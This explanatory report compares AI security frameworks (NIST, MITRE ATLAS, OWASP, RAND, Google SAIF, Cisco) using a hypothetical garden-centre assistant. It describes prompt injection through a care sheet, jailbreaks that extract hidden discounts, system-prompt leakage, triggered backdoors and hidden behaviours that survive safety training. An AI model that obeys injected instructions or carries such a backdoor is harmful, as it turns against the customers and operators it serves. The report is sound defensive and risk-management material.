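# Securing AI systems across their lifecycle: frameworks for adversarial attacks, supply-chain weaknesses and multimodal vulnerabilities

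## What an AI security framework is for, and the terms it uses

An AI security framework is a published structure for finding, treating or checking the risks that attackers pose to an AI system. Some frameworks are catalogues of threats, and some are catalogues of controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit a threat. Others describe a management process, including who decides which risks matter, who approves a release and how often to review the risks. The AI system to be protected includes the model, its data, software, tools and interfaces, and the people who run it.

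Many companies have adopted AI before learning how to protect it. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) write that only 29 percent of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. The figure comes from Cisco's own research, and Cisco has a commercial interest in the finding because it makes networking and security products.

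Part of the difficulty is that security engineers and machine-learning researchers use different words for the same things. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) tried to standardise the terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as voluntary guidance. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI, though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the legal definitions remain unchanged for now. The draft new edition that NIST (2026) released for comment in November therefore uses the new term and concentrates on "Agentic SI Systems", or agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service.

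### How an AI system is put together

An imaginary garden centre wants an assistant for its customers. When a customer sends a photograph of a sick plant, the assistant identifies the problem, looks up a care sheet and offers to order a treatment.

The garden centre will probably rent or download a foundation model rather than build its own. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that a specialised developer has trained on an enormous quantity of text and images, much of it from the public internet. In this first training, called pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make later predictions slightly better. The weights hold what the model has learned and are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. Nobody reads all of the training data. Vassilev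 and colleagues cite an estimate by Hoffmann and colleagues that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) to make the best use of its computing budget.

A second, much smaller round of training turns the text predictor into something a shop could let its customers use. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on good sample answers written by people. People also compare answers, and a separate model learns from their choices to score new ones. The developer then trains the main model to earn high scores. In this round, the developer also teaches the model to refuse certain requests.

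The garden centre then adds a system prompt, a standing instruction in plain language to be brief and stick to plants. It adds a search step that finds relevant care sheets and pastes them into the model's input, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. It also connects tools for checking stock and placing orders, which makes the assistant an agent. When a customer asks a question, the model receives the system prompt, the customer's words, the photograph, the care sheet and the stock figures as a single input.

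Several organisations have now contributed to this system. A weakness in the foundation model can reappear in every product that others build on it, and the garden centre's additions open routes of attack that the model's developer had no chance to test.

### What an attacker can touch at each stage

Authors divide the lifecycle of an AI system differently. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the US research institute RAND, has four phases (design, develop, deploy, operate), while Chang and colleagues begin at data collection and end with incident response. Dividing the lifecycle into seven stages separates the main openings for attack.

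| Stage | What the builders do | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose the task, suppliers, staff and computing | Employees, vendors, the plans |
| Data collection | Gather and label examples | Public web pages, shared datasets, the work of outside labellers |
| Training | Fit the weights to the data | Training code and settings, the weights, the machines |
| Evaluation | Test the model before release | Test data and results, so that a flawed model passes |
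| Deployment | Install the model, write the system prompt, connect tools | The weights, access keys, the programming interface |
| Operation | Serve users, collect feedback, update | Questions, images, retrieved documents, tool results, feedback |
| Retirement | Switch the system off and delete it | Forgotten copies of weights, old logs, keys that still work |

The stage matters because a defence that works at one stage may do nothing at another. Checking the training data, for example, does not protect the assistant from a hostile web page it reads a year later. Most kinds of protection still have to run throughout the lifecycle. RAND sorts its controls into 15 families and places 11 of them, including access control, logging and supply-chain security, in all four of its phases. Decommissioning appears in two phases, operation and design. It belongs in design because a system is hard to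 delete if its builders never recorded where the copies were.

### Why ordinary software security is not enough

An AI system is still software, so it needs passwords, network defences and up-to-date packages. Vassilev and colleagues focus on attacks that exploit the fact that a model learns its behaviour from data, and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to the existing cybersecurity literature.

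In an ordinary program, an engineer can usually trace a flaw to particular lines of code. When a model mistakes ferns for cacti, the flaw is somewhere in its weights and is hard to find. Modern cryptography often relies on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and such defences have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting hostile inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later got round thirteen defences by tailoring an attack to each one.

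A language model also takes instructions and data through the same input. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The garden centre has no equivalent fix, because its assistant has to read the care sheet to use it, and a sentence in the care sheet that looks like an instruction arrives in the same form as a real one.

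Repair is also harder. A developer who finds a flaw can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but retraining changes other behaviour too. Adversarial training, in which developers add hostile examples labelled with the correct answers to the training data, usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Some flaws also remain after retraining. Researchers have built hidden behaviours into models that persisted through later fine-tuning and safety training. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously.

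### The main classes of attack

Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model gives a wrong or forbidden result. For example, a patterned sticker on a flowerpot can make the assistant call the fern in it a cactus, though any person can see that it is a fern. Researchers have used black and white stickers to make classifiers misidentify road signs. Much of the research concerns changes that an attacker computes mathematically, but real attackers often use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages was uncertain about and identified 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

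Poisoning is tampering with data or model weights to make a model misbehave. If a prankster fills a public photo collection with daisies labelled as roses, a model that learns from the collection may call daisies roses. Poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is much harder to notice than crude poisoning that worsens a model's overall performance, which tends to show up in its accuracy figures. The documented cases involve systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, less than 24 hours after releasing it in 2016.

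A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The garden assistant might name every plant correctly in normal photographs but answer "tulip" whenever a photograph has a small yellow square in the corner. Ordinary tests miss this because their photographs don't have the square. Gu and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning training data, though someone who controls the training code or the model's design can also plant one.

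Prompt injection places instructions in a model's input that override what its operator or user intended. Suppose a care sheet contains an instruction to end every answer with a limerick, and the assistant complies. This injection is indirect because it came in a document. It would be direct if the customer had typed it. Limericks are only a nuisance, but this assistant can also place orders, so an injection could make it place one that the customer didn't want.

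A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it was trained or told to refuse. The garden centre has told its assistant never to reveal next week's discounts, and a customer gets them anyway by asking for them as part of a story. Here the user is the attacker, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is often the victim. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, since a customer's message that overrides the system prompt to get the discounts is both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection.

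Model extraction means reconstructing a model, or its behaviour, from its answers. For example, a rival shop might send the assistant thousands of plant photographs, record the replies and train its own model to imitate them. Jagielski and colleagues showed that it is impossible to obtain an exact copy this way, but a copy that performs about as well is enough for the rival, or for an attacker who wants a model to practise attacks on.

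Privacy attacks extract information about the data behind a system. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set, typically because models make smaller errors on examples they were trained on. This can be harmless, but if the training data came from a medical study of a rare disease, it would reveal a diagnosis. Other attacks recover the training examples themselves, or a general fact about them, such as the share of people with some sensitive characteristic. Attacks on generative systems may also target the system prompt or private documents that the model can look up.

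### What attackers want, and what they know

Security engineers traditionally sort harm under three headings. Confidentiality fails when secrets leak, integrity when a system produces wrong results that suit the attacker, and availability when legitimate users cannot get service. An attacker can damage availability just by sending inputs that take a model unusually long to process. Vassilev and colleagues call the first heading "privacy" and add a fourth for generative AI, misuse, in which the attacker tries to get past the owner's limits on what the system will produce. Their index lists prompt injection under all four headings, so an organisation that lists only "prompt injection" as a risk has not specified which of these harms concerns it.

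Attacks also differ in what the attacker can control. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of training data, control of the model's weights, control of outside documents that the system will read, and query access, which any customer has.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only send queries, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Testers use white-box assumptions to find the worst case, and these assumptions are partly true for a model whose weights anyone can download. Keeping a model's details secret gives only limited protection. Recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it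 and try them on the real target, where they often work. The hardest fair test is the adaptive attack, which a tester designs with knowledge of the defence it will face.

### Security and safety

AI security deals with attempts to steal, corrupt, misuse or disable an AI system. AI safety deals with harm from the system's behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks it. If the garden assistant misreads the photograph and recommends a weedkiller that ruins a lawn, that is a safety failure. If it recommends the weedkiller because somebody altered the care sheet, that is also a security failure.

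Usage of the terms "AI security" and "AI safety" varies. Chang and colleagues define AI security as keeping AI systems accountable and protecting them, at every stage of the lifecycle, against "unauthorized use, availability attacks, and integrity compromise". They define AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems "behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". Accountability is unusual in a definition of security. They include it because agents act with permissions that people have given them, and somebody has to be able to trace and control what the agents do. The definition doesn't name confidentiality, although they cite it as one of the principles behind the definition. They argue for managing AI security and AI safety together.

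NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction, though between kinds of incident and without a formal definition. It separates cybersecurity attacks on AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy likewise excludes failures that occur without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. Misuse is harder to classify, because the taxonomy counts getting past a model's restrictions as an attack, while the workshop's wording groups misuse with the other harms. One way to reconcile them is to treat the jailbreak as a security event and whatever the person does with the answer as a safety event, but an organisation with separate teams for the two should agree in advance which team will respond.

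"AI security" can also mean using AI to defend ordinary computer systems. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, treats this as a separate subject from managing the risks to AI systems.

### Threat, vulnerability, control and risk

Security frameworks depend on distinguishing between threats, vulnerabilities and controls, terms that people use loosely in conversation. A threat is something that could happen, such as a stranger adding a line to a care sheet that makes the assistant order a hundred bags of compost. The vulnerability is the weakness that would let the threat succeed. Here, the assistant follows instructions in retrieved documents and can place orders without asking. A control could be a rule that the customer must confirm every purchase. The assistant might still follow the stranger's instructions, but it couldn't buy the compost without the customer's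 approval.

Risk depends on both how exposed a system is to such an event and how severe the outcome would be, roughly as Vassilev and colleagues define it. So the same vulnerability can carry very different risks. Without the ordering tool, the tampered care sheet produces little more than a silly answer.

An organisation can use risk estimates to decide what to do first. RAND ranks the controls for each phase by how much risk they could remove, calculated as a weighted sum over threats and vulnerabilities catalogued by OWASP, a software-security non-profit, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. RAND offers the ranking only as a starting point, because other organisations will face different threats and will already have some controls in place. Vassilev and colleagues give no general answer on how much risk to accept, because they think it depends too much on the use. A hospital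 that uses a model to read scans, for example, can probably tolerate less risk of it being fooled than a garden centre that uses much the same model to answer questions about plants.

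## Choosing among the published frameworks

Threat catalogues, control catalogues and management processes serve different purposes. A fourth kind of framework, the ranked list, identifies the few risks that its compilers consider most urgent. The garden centre could follow a management process fully and never learn that a care sheet can contain instructions to the assistant. It could also read a whole threat catalogue without giving anyone the authority to switch the assistant off. Most organisations therefore need two or three frameworks.

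### Threat catalogues

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev et al.) is a guide to identifying attacks on AI systems. It separates predictive AI, which labels or scores things, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It then classifies each attack by the lifecycle stage at which it happens, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control. An index at the front of the March 2025 edition lists 23 kinds of attack, each with its own identifier, under five headings: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain.

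Vassilev and colleagues give indirect prompt injection, for example, the identifier NISTAML.015. Under it, they explain that the attacker needs control of an outside resource that the model will read, describe the techniques researchers have demonstrated for each kind of harm, and finish with the defences and their limits. The identifiers are useful in contracts and test reports, because "we tested for NISTAML.015" is harder to misread than "we tested for prompt injection".

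The index is better for looking up attacks than for counting them. Prompt injection has one identifier, listed under four headings, while model poisoning has three, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. Two more identifiers, both for ways of disrupting a service through injected text, appear in the body of the document but not in the index. A company's count of the NIST attacks it has covered therefore depends partly on how NIST assigned and indexed the identifiers.

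The March 2025 edition has less than a page on agent security. The November draft of its successor, NIST Special Publication 2400-102, has an index of attacks on agents alongside the general one. The comment period runs until 18 December 2026, so the entries may still change. For now, the 2025 edition is the better one to cite for readers who need stable references, and the draft is useful as extra reading on agents.

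MITRE ATLAS covers similar ground from the attacker's side. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. ATLAS uses the same format as MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, which gives security teams a common vocabulary for describing break-ins to ordinary computer networks. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes a tactic as what the attacker wants to achieve at one point in an attack, and a technique as a way of achieving it. Sub-techniques are variants of a technique, and mitigations are defences against particular techniques. Case studies trace actual attacks through the catalogue step by step. The data is also machine-readable, so security teams can load it into their monitoring software.

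Most of the tactics in ATLAS are the same as in ATT&CK. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security analysts, singles out two that are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers the level of access an attacker gains to the model, from sending queries through a public interface to holding the weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on. ATLAS also extends beyond text. A copy of the ATLAS data kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, includes a sub-technique for physical objects, covering patterns on stickers or T-shirts that confuse a model and laser pointers or light bulbs that interfere with the sensor.

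Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique in ATLAS with the strength of the evidence for it. *Updates* (MITRE, 2025) defines "feasible" as having worked in research, "demonstrated" as having worked in a realistic test, and "realized" as having been used by a real attacker. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter for these labels on the ATLAS website. A team with little time can start with the realized techniques, but it should also consider the others, because the labels depend on what people have reported, and a stealthy theft of model weights may never appear in a case study.

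ATLAS is growing quickly. The September 2025 release had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. According to CyberDefenders, the May 2026 release had 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. The number of techniques thus grew by about half in eight months. Techniques involving AI agents account for a good part of that growth. Vectra AI counts 14 that came from one collaboration with the security company Zenity in autumn 2025. MITRE now releases a new version every month, so a report that cites an ATLAS technique should also give the release.

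MITRE (2026) used the ATLAS catalogue to investigate incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. Its team matched the behaviour in each incident to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of steps and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques the attackers depended on. A long catalogue is most useful for finding chokepoints, because a defence at one of them can stop several attacks that otherwise look different.

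MITRE has also begun adding AI attacks to ATT&CK itself. Version 20, published on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, as 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. Security teams that have never used ATLAS will now come across these attacks in the catalogue they already use.

### Ranked lists

OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* is far shorter than either catalogue. It covers applications that use large language models (LLMs), and each entry explains a risk, gives scenarios and suggests defences. OWASP released the new edition in August and credits it to hundreds of security experts and research on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). The table lists the ten entries, each with an example from the garden centre.

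| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What it could mean for the garden centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A care sheet contains an instruction, and the assistant obeys it |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The assistant gives out another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can place orders of any size without asking |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The downloaded model is not the one its developer released |
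| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | False plant names in customer feedback enter the next round of fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Automated queries run up an enormous computing bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant confidently recommends a treatment that kills the plant |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | A customer gets the assistant to recite its system prompt |
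| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A search for care sheets also returns a supplier's private price list |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The shop's website runs code contained in the assistant's reply |

Excessive agency means that a system has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP's project links the growing concern about it to the spread of agents. The eighth entry, on hidden context, now covers developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information as well as the system prompt. OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover all of it, keeping passwords and access tokens elsewhere, and never relying on it alone to enforce a rule. If the garden centre wants to cap discounts at 10 percent, the till has to enforce the cap, because the model may not follow an instruction in the system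 prompt.

The ninth entry concerns the search step. Many systems store each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The search returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. If several companies share a store, a customer of one may be able to infer what is in another's documents even when the login system works.

OWASP publishes a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, first released in December 2025. Its entries cover hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, and poisoning of memory or context. The other four are insecure communication between agents, failures that cascade between agents, exploitation of people's trust in an agent, and rogue agents. The garden centre has a single agent, so it can review communication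 between agents briefly. It should give more time to tools and privileges, because its assistant can spend money.

### Control catalogues and lifecycle guides

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* begins with baseline controls that every system must have, then deliberately returns to them in each of its four phases to explain how to adapt them. For the garden centre, access control means limiting who can see the plans during design and who holds the ordering tool's keys during operation. Some control families start later, with checks on the model's output beginning in the develop phase and runtime monitoring at deployment. Within each phase, a reader can start with the controls that RAND ranks highest. The ranking is based on two threat catalogues, so a threat missing from both does not raise the rank of the control that would stop it.

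Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) began in 2023 as six broad principles, such as extending a company's existing security foundations to its AI systems. The risk map that Google added later is more practical. As first published, it covers 15 risks across four layers of a system: data, infrastructure, model and application. For each risk, the map shows where the problem enters, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it. These points can be far apart, since poisoned data may enter months before anyone sees a wrong answer. The map also assigns controls to the organisation that creates the model, the one that uses it, or both. This helps small companies, which can otherwise waste days on controls that only the model's developer could apply. Google added a map of risks to agents in 2025.

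The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix is a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and it extends a matrix that cloud providers already use. Each row lists what an organisation should achieve, who is responsible for it, which system layer and lifecycle stages it concerns, and which kinds of threat it addresses. An accompanying questionnaire rewrites the rows as questions that a buyer can ask a supplier. The matrix is tedious to read from beginning to end and works better as a reference for a team that has to show an auditor, row by row, what it has done.

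NIST has been developing two sets of guidance that connect AI to its general security publications. One set, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for ordinary information systems. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system, adjusts them and adds explanations. NIST proposed five overlays in 2025, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. They were still in development in January 2026, when NIST (2026) included them in a workshop.

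The Cyber AI Profile extends the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which many companies already use to organise their security work. The framework consists of outcomes, such as knowing what equipment the company owns or being able to restore it after an attack. As Inside Privacy explains, the draft profile applies those outcomes to three AI subjects: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. A security manager can therefore extend an outcome the company already tracks, such as its equipment inventory, to models and datasets. NIST published the profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. According to National Law Review, an initial public draft was to follow, so the December text is two steps away from a final version.

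### Management processes

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibility and sets its policies. Under Map, it describes what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it assesses those risks, and under Manage, it decides which to treat first and treats them. The unofficial summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories under the four functions. Each subcategory describes a result, and the organisation chooses how to achieve it.

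Under Govern, the garden centre's owner might name a manager who can turn off the ordering tool. Under Map, the manager writes down that the assistant reads care sheets from outside suppliers and can spend money. Under Measure, somebody tests how often a tampered care sheet changes an order. Under Manage, the manager requires customers to confirm every purchase and sets a date to test again. The framework doesn't list attacks to try at the Measure step, so the tester needs a catalogue of them.

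Security is only a small part of the AI RMF. Its supplement for generative AI, published in July 2024, covers information security as one of 12 risks. The others include made-up answers, bias, intellectual property and environmental impact. A company can do a lot of good work under the framework without much improving its defences against attackers.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The new name follows the government's switch from "AI" to "Super Intelligence". The four functions remain, so a company that has organized its procedures around them can probably keep that structure and check for changes in the detail. The White House also influenced the revision. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from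 the framework. OWASP, by contrast, moved misinformation from ninth place to seventh on its list. A company concerned about wrong or misleading answers should put that risk on its own list, whatever NIST's final text contains.

### How the frameworks compare

In the table below, "no heading" means that a framework has no entry, family or category devoted to the subject, although its text may mention it.

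| Framework | Kind | Lifecycle stages | Supply chain | Multimodal | Agents | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST adversarial ML taxonomy (2025, with 2026 draft) | Threat catalogue | Training and deployment | Own heading in the index | Short discussion | Brief in 2025; own index in the draft | Defences and their limits for each class of attack |
| MITRE ATLAS | Threat catalogue | Follows the steps of an attack instead | Techniques and case studies | Physical objects and sensors | Many techniques since 2025 | Mitigations for particular techniques |
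| OWASP LLM list (2026) | Ranked list | None | Fourth entry | No heading | Third entry | Suggestions under each entry |
| OWASP agent list | Ranked list | None | One entry | No heading | Whole list | Suggestions under each entry |
| RAND guide | Lifecycle guide | Design, develop, deploy, operate | Own family, in all phases | No heading | No heading | 15 families, in order of priority |
| Google SAIF | Risk map with controls | Uses layers of the system instead | Several risks | No heading | Own map | Divided between model creators and users |
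| AI Controls Matrix | Control catalogue | Preparation to retirement | Own domain | No heading | No heading | 243 objectives |
| NIST control overlays (in development) | Control catalogue | Separate overlay for developers | Through SP 800-53 | No heading | Two of five planned overlays | Selected from SP 800-53 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft) | Control guide | Uses security outcomes instead | Own category | No heading | No heading | Considerations for each outcome |
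| NIST AI RMF (2023, with 2026 draft) | Management process | All, in a repeating cycle | Outcomes on third parties | No heading | No heading in 2023 | Outcomes, with few technical details |

The multimodal column has the fewest entries. An organisation whose system takes photographs, speech or sensor readings can get general security advice from any of these frameworks, but it will have to use the NIST taxonomy, ATLAS and the research literature for descriptions of specific attacks. Coverage of agents was similarly thin until 2025, but has since grown to include a list, a map, a draft index and dozens of techniques.

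### How three organisations might combine them

The garden centre has no security team, so it should start with OWASP's LLM list and add the agent list because its assistant can place orders. Someone who knows the system can go through both in an afternoon, noting for each entry whether it applies, what damage it could do and which existing controls would limit it. The controls marked for model users in SAIF, or RAND's tables for the deploy and operate phases, can then help fill the gaps. Some gaps will remain. For example, the garden centre can't inspect the data behind a foundation model, so the best it can do about poisoning at that stage is to question the supplier, perhaps using a few questions from the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire. The owner also needs to name someone who can switch off the ordering tool, including on Sundays. The garden centre doesn't need all 72 subcategories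 of the AI RMF.

A model developer controls the training data, the weights and the machines, so attackers have many more targets. The NIST taxonomy works well as the master list because it covers training as well as use and separates attacks that a short list would merge. For instance, membership inference and training-data extraction need different tests and remedies. For each relevant class, the developer's testers can look up techniques and case studies in ATLAS, try the techniques on the model and record the results. RAND's guide or the AI Controls Matrix then supplies controls for the weaknesses they find. The developer should keep only one master list and record beside each item its name in the other frameworks. Otherwise, NIST's "model poisoning" and OWASP's "data and model poisoning" may become two tickets with different owners, each assuming that the other is handling a tampered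 download.

A bank has to satisfy outside examiners as well as itself. OCC (2026), a framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates US national banks, guides examiners who evaluate how banks use AI. Its 16 components include risk classification, human oversight, vendor risk, cybersecurity, testing and independent challenge by internal audit. A bank can't answer an examiner's questions about vendor risk with a list of ten attacks, so it would do better to start with the AI RMF, which covers decisions and responsibilities. If it already uses the Cybersecurity Framework, it can add the Cyber AI Profile. The consultancy KPMG (2026) reports that NIST intends all three to work together, and expects that regulators may come to use the voluntary profile as a benchmark for diligence. The bank can record its evidence in the AI Controls Matrix.

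The bank still needs a threat catalogue. Without one, it may keep thorough minutes of its meetings but overlook the risk that its loan assistant reads documents written by applicants.

These combinations also account for frameworks changing at different speeds. MITRE updates ATLAS monthly, while nearly four years passed between the first AI RMF and the draft of its successor. An organisation can keep the same process for years if that process includes a date for rechecking the catalogue.

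### When a ranked list becomes a checklist

OWASP's list is a good starting point because its ten entries are easy to remember, present and tick off. That ease also leads to misuse, because a manager who sees ten ticks may conclude that the system is secure, when the ticks mean only that somebody considered ten subjects.

OWASP's 2026 list has no separate entry for model theft, which had one in the first list in 2023, or for evasion by altered images. The prompt injection entry applies to a photograph of a fern that contains written instructions, but none of the ten entries describes the attack well if the photograph instead shows a patterned sticker that makes the model see a cactus. The list is meant for language-model applications, so this isn't a flaw, but a company that treats the list as complete will overlook the threats it leaves out. Because the list isn't divided by lifecycle stage,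 it is just as easy to miss forgotten access keys and old copies of the weights when a system is retired.

The ranking can also mislead. Improper output handling fell from fifth place in 2025 to tenth in 2026. A company that only had time for the top five entries would have checked in 2025 whether its website runs code from the model's replies, but skipped that check in 2026, even if its website hadn't changed. OWASP ranks risks for LLM applications in general, so a team whose system passes every reply straight into a database should treat improper output handling as one of its top priorities, despite its low rank.

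Ticking off the risks separately also hides how they combine. SC Media reports that the guidance stresses their growing overlap. If a tampered care sheet causes an unwanted order, the incident involves both prompt injection and excessive agency, and perhaps the supply chain if the sheet came from a supplier. A team that works through the entries one at a time might buy a filter for prompt injection and leave the ordering tool unchanged. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such filters are also open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. If the filter failed, requiring the customer's confirmation would still block the order.

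The 2026 edition of OWASP's list maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks and taxonomies, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, so a reader who finds that a risk applies can look up the detailed techniques. Because the mapping starts from those ten risks, someone looking for other threats has to start from the system itself and ask what an attacker could reach.

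## Listing the threats to a system with an integrated taxonomy

An organisation can try to list the threats to its system with a single catalogue instead of combining several. Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework is the most explicit attempt to put everything into one scheme, including harmful answers that a model gives when nobody is attacking it. Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) reported the launch on 16 December 2025 and attributed the need for another framework to the number of AI-specific threats missing from existing ones.

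### Four levels and a numbering system

Chang and colleagues put 19 objectives, the things an attacker may want to achieve, at the top of the taxonomy. Below these are 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, terms they use in much the same sense as MITRE ATLAS. The lowest level, procedures, consists of the exact steps and tools used in particular attacks. Chang and colleagues don't list or count these because there are too many and they change too quickly.

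The codes follow the taxonomy's levels. Objective OB-008 is data privacy violations, AITech-8.2 is the technique of data exfiltration or exposure, and AISubtech-8.2.1 is the subtechnique of training data exposure. Anyone who finds AISubtech-8.2.1 in a test report can use its first number to identify the objective. In its launch post, Cisco suggests that executives work with objectives, security leaders with techniques, engineers and researchers with subtechniques, and specialist testers with procedures.

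The taxonomy lists each technique under a single objective, although many attacks serve several. Detection evasion, for example, is under supply chain compromise, yet Chang and colleagues note that it helps with nearly every other objective. Backdoors are there too, as a variant of detection evasion, while training data poisoning is under "feedback loop manipulation". A company that reads only the techniques under its priority objectives could easily miss both backdoors and data poisoning. Reading all 40 techniques is safer and doesn't take long.

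The taxonomy also divides its objectives unevenly. The jailbreak objective has one technique, also called jailbreak. Objective 15, harmful, misleading or inaccurate content, has one technique but 25 subtechniques, more than a fifth of the total. These subtechniques are Cisco's categories of harmful content, and they apply to both user inputs and system outputs. Sixteen concern safety harms and toxicity, from profanity and harassment to weapons. Four concern misinformation and unauthorised financial, legal or medical advice. The remaining five cover malicious code, other help with cyberattacks, infringement of intellectual property, confidential business data and personal data.

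Cisco has also published longer lists for particular parts of a system. One covers 14 types of threat to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Another covers the supply chain and gives a total of 22 types, but the text names 23 because one group described as having five members has six. Entries in both lists refer to the main taxonomy and add warning signs, a severity level and suggested defences. Cisco promised a further list for agents in the report, and the launch post gives a total of 17 threats to A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate with each other.

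### What Cisco has done with it in 2026

The taxonomy seems to have changed little in the months after its release. *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026), a conference presentation from February, still listed 19 objectives and more than 150 techniques and subtechniques. Cisco's work on the taxonomy in 2026 has mostly involved connecting it to tools. Also in February, Cisco announced that AI Defense, its commercial security product, would map to the framework.

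Chang's presentation shows how this works for model files. A scanner gives each finding an evidence code for what it detected in the file and a taxonomy code for the kind of attack the finding could belong to. Each evidence code has a severity from low to critical. Suspicious code in a dataset script is rated low, for example, while a hidden trigger in a model is rated critical. Cisco also released *Skill Scanner*, a free scanner for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. Its documentation warns that a scan with no findings does not show that a skill is safe.

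Another addition addresses a gap that Chang and colleagues had acknowledged in the first release, which did not yet match its objectives comprehensively to controls. In early 2026 Chang, Anderson and colleagues announced that AIUC-1, a standard for evaluating AI agents, would link the framework's risks to specific requirements. For direct prompt injection, these are third-party testing, detection of hostile input, and real-time filtering. The group promised a full table of these links later.

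By November, Cisco's standard reports on red-team tests (simulated attacks) mapped their results to the framework as well as to OWASP, MITRE and NIST, according to *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026). Chang and Varakantam concede that standard tests can't cover the risks specific to one organisation's application. Cisco sells adaptive tests for those risks. The customer describes in plain language what to look for, and an automated attacker adjusts its approach to the system's responses. Cisco is adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to help plan these attacks.

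Anyone who uses the codes should write the name and the date of the source beside them, because Cisco has not used them consistently. OB-002 is data theft in the body of the December report but jailbreak in the appendix. Tool shadowing is AISubtech-12.1.4 in that appendix and 12.1.5 in one of Chang's slides. The links to other frameworks also go out of date. Chang's slides link training data poisoning to the fourth entry on OWASP's 2025 list, which became the fifth in August.

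### An insurer's claims assistant

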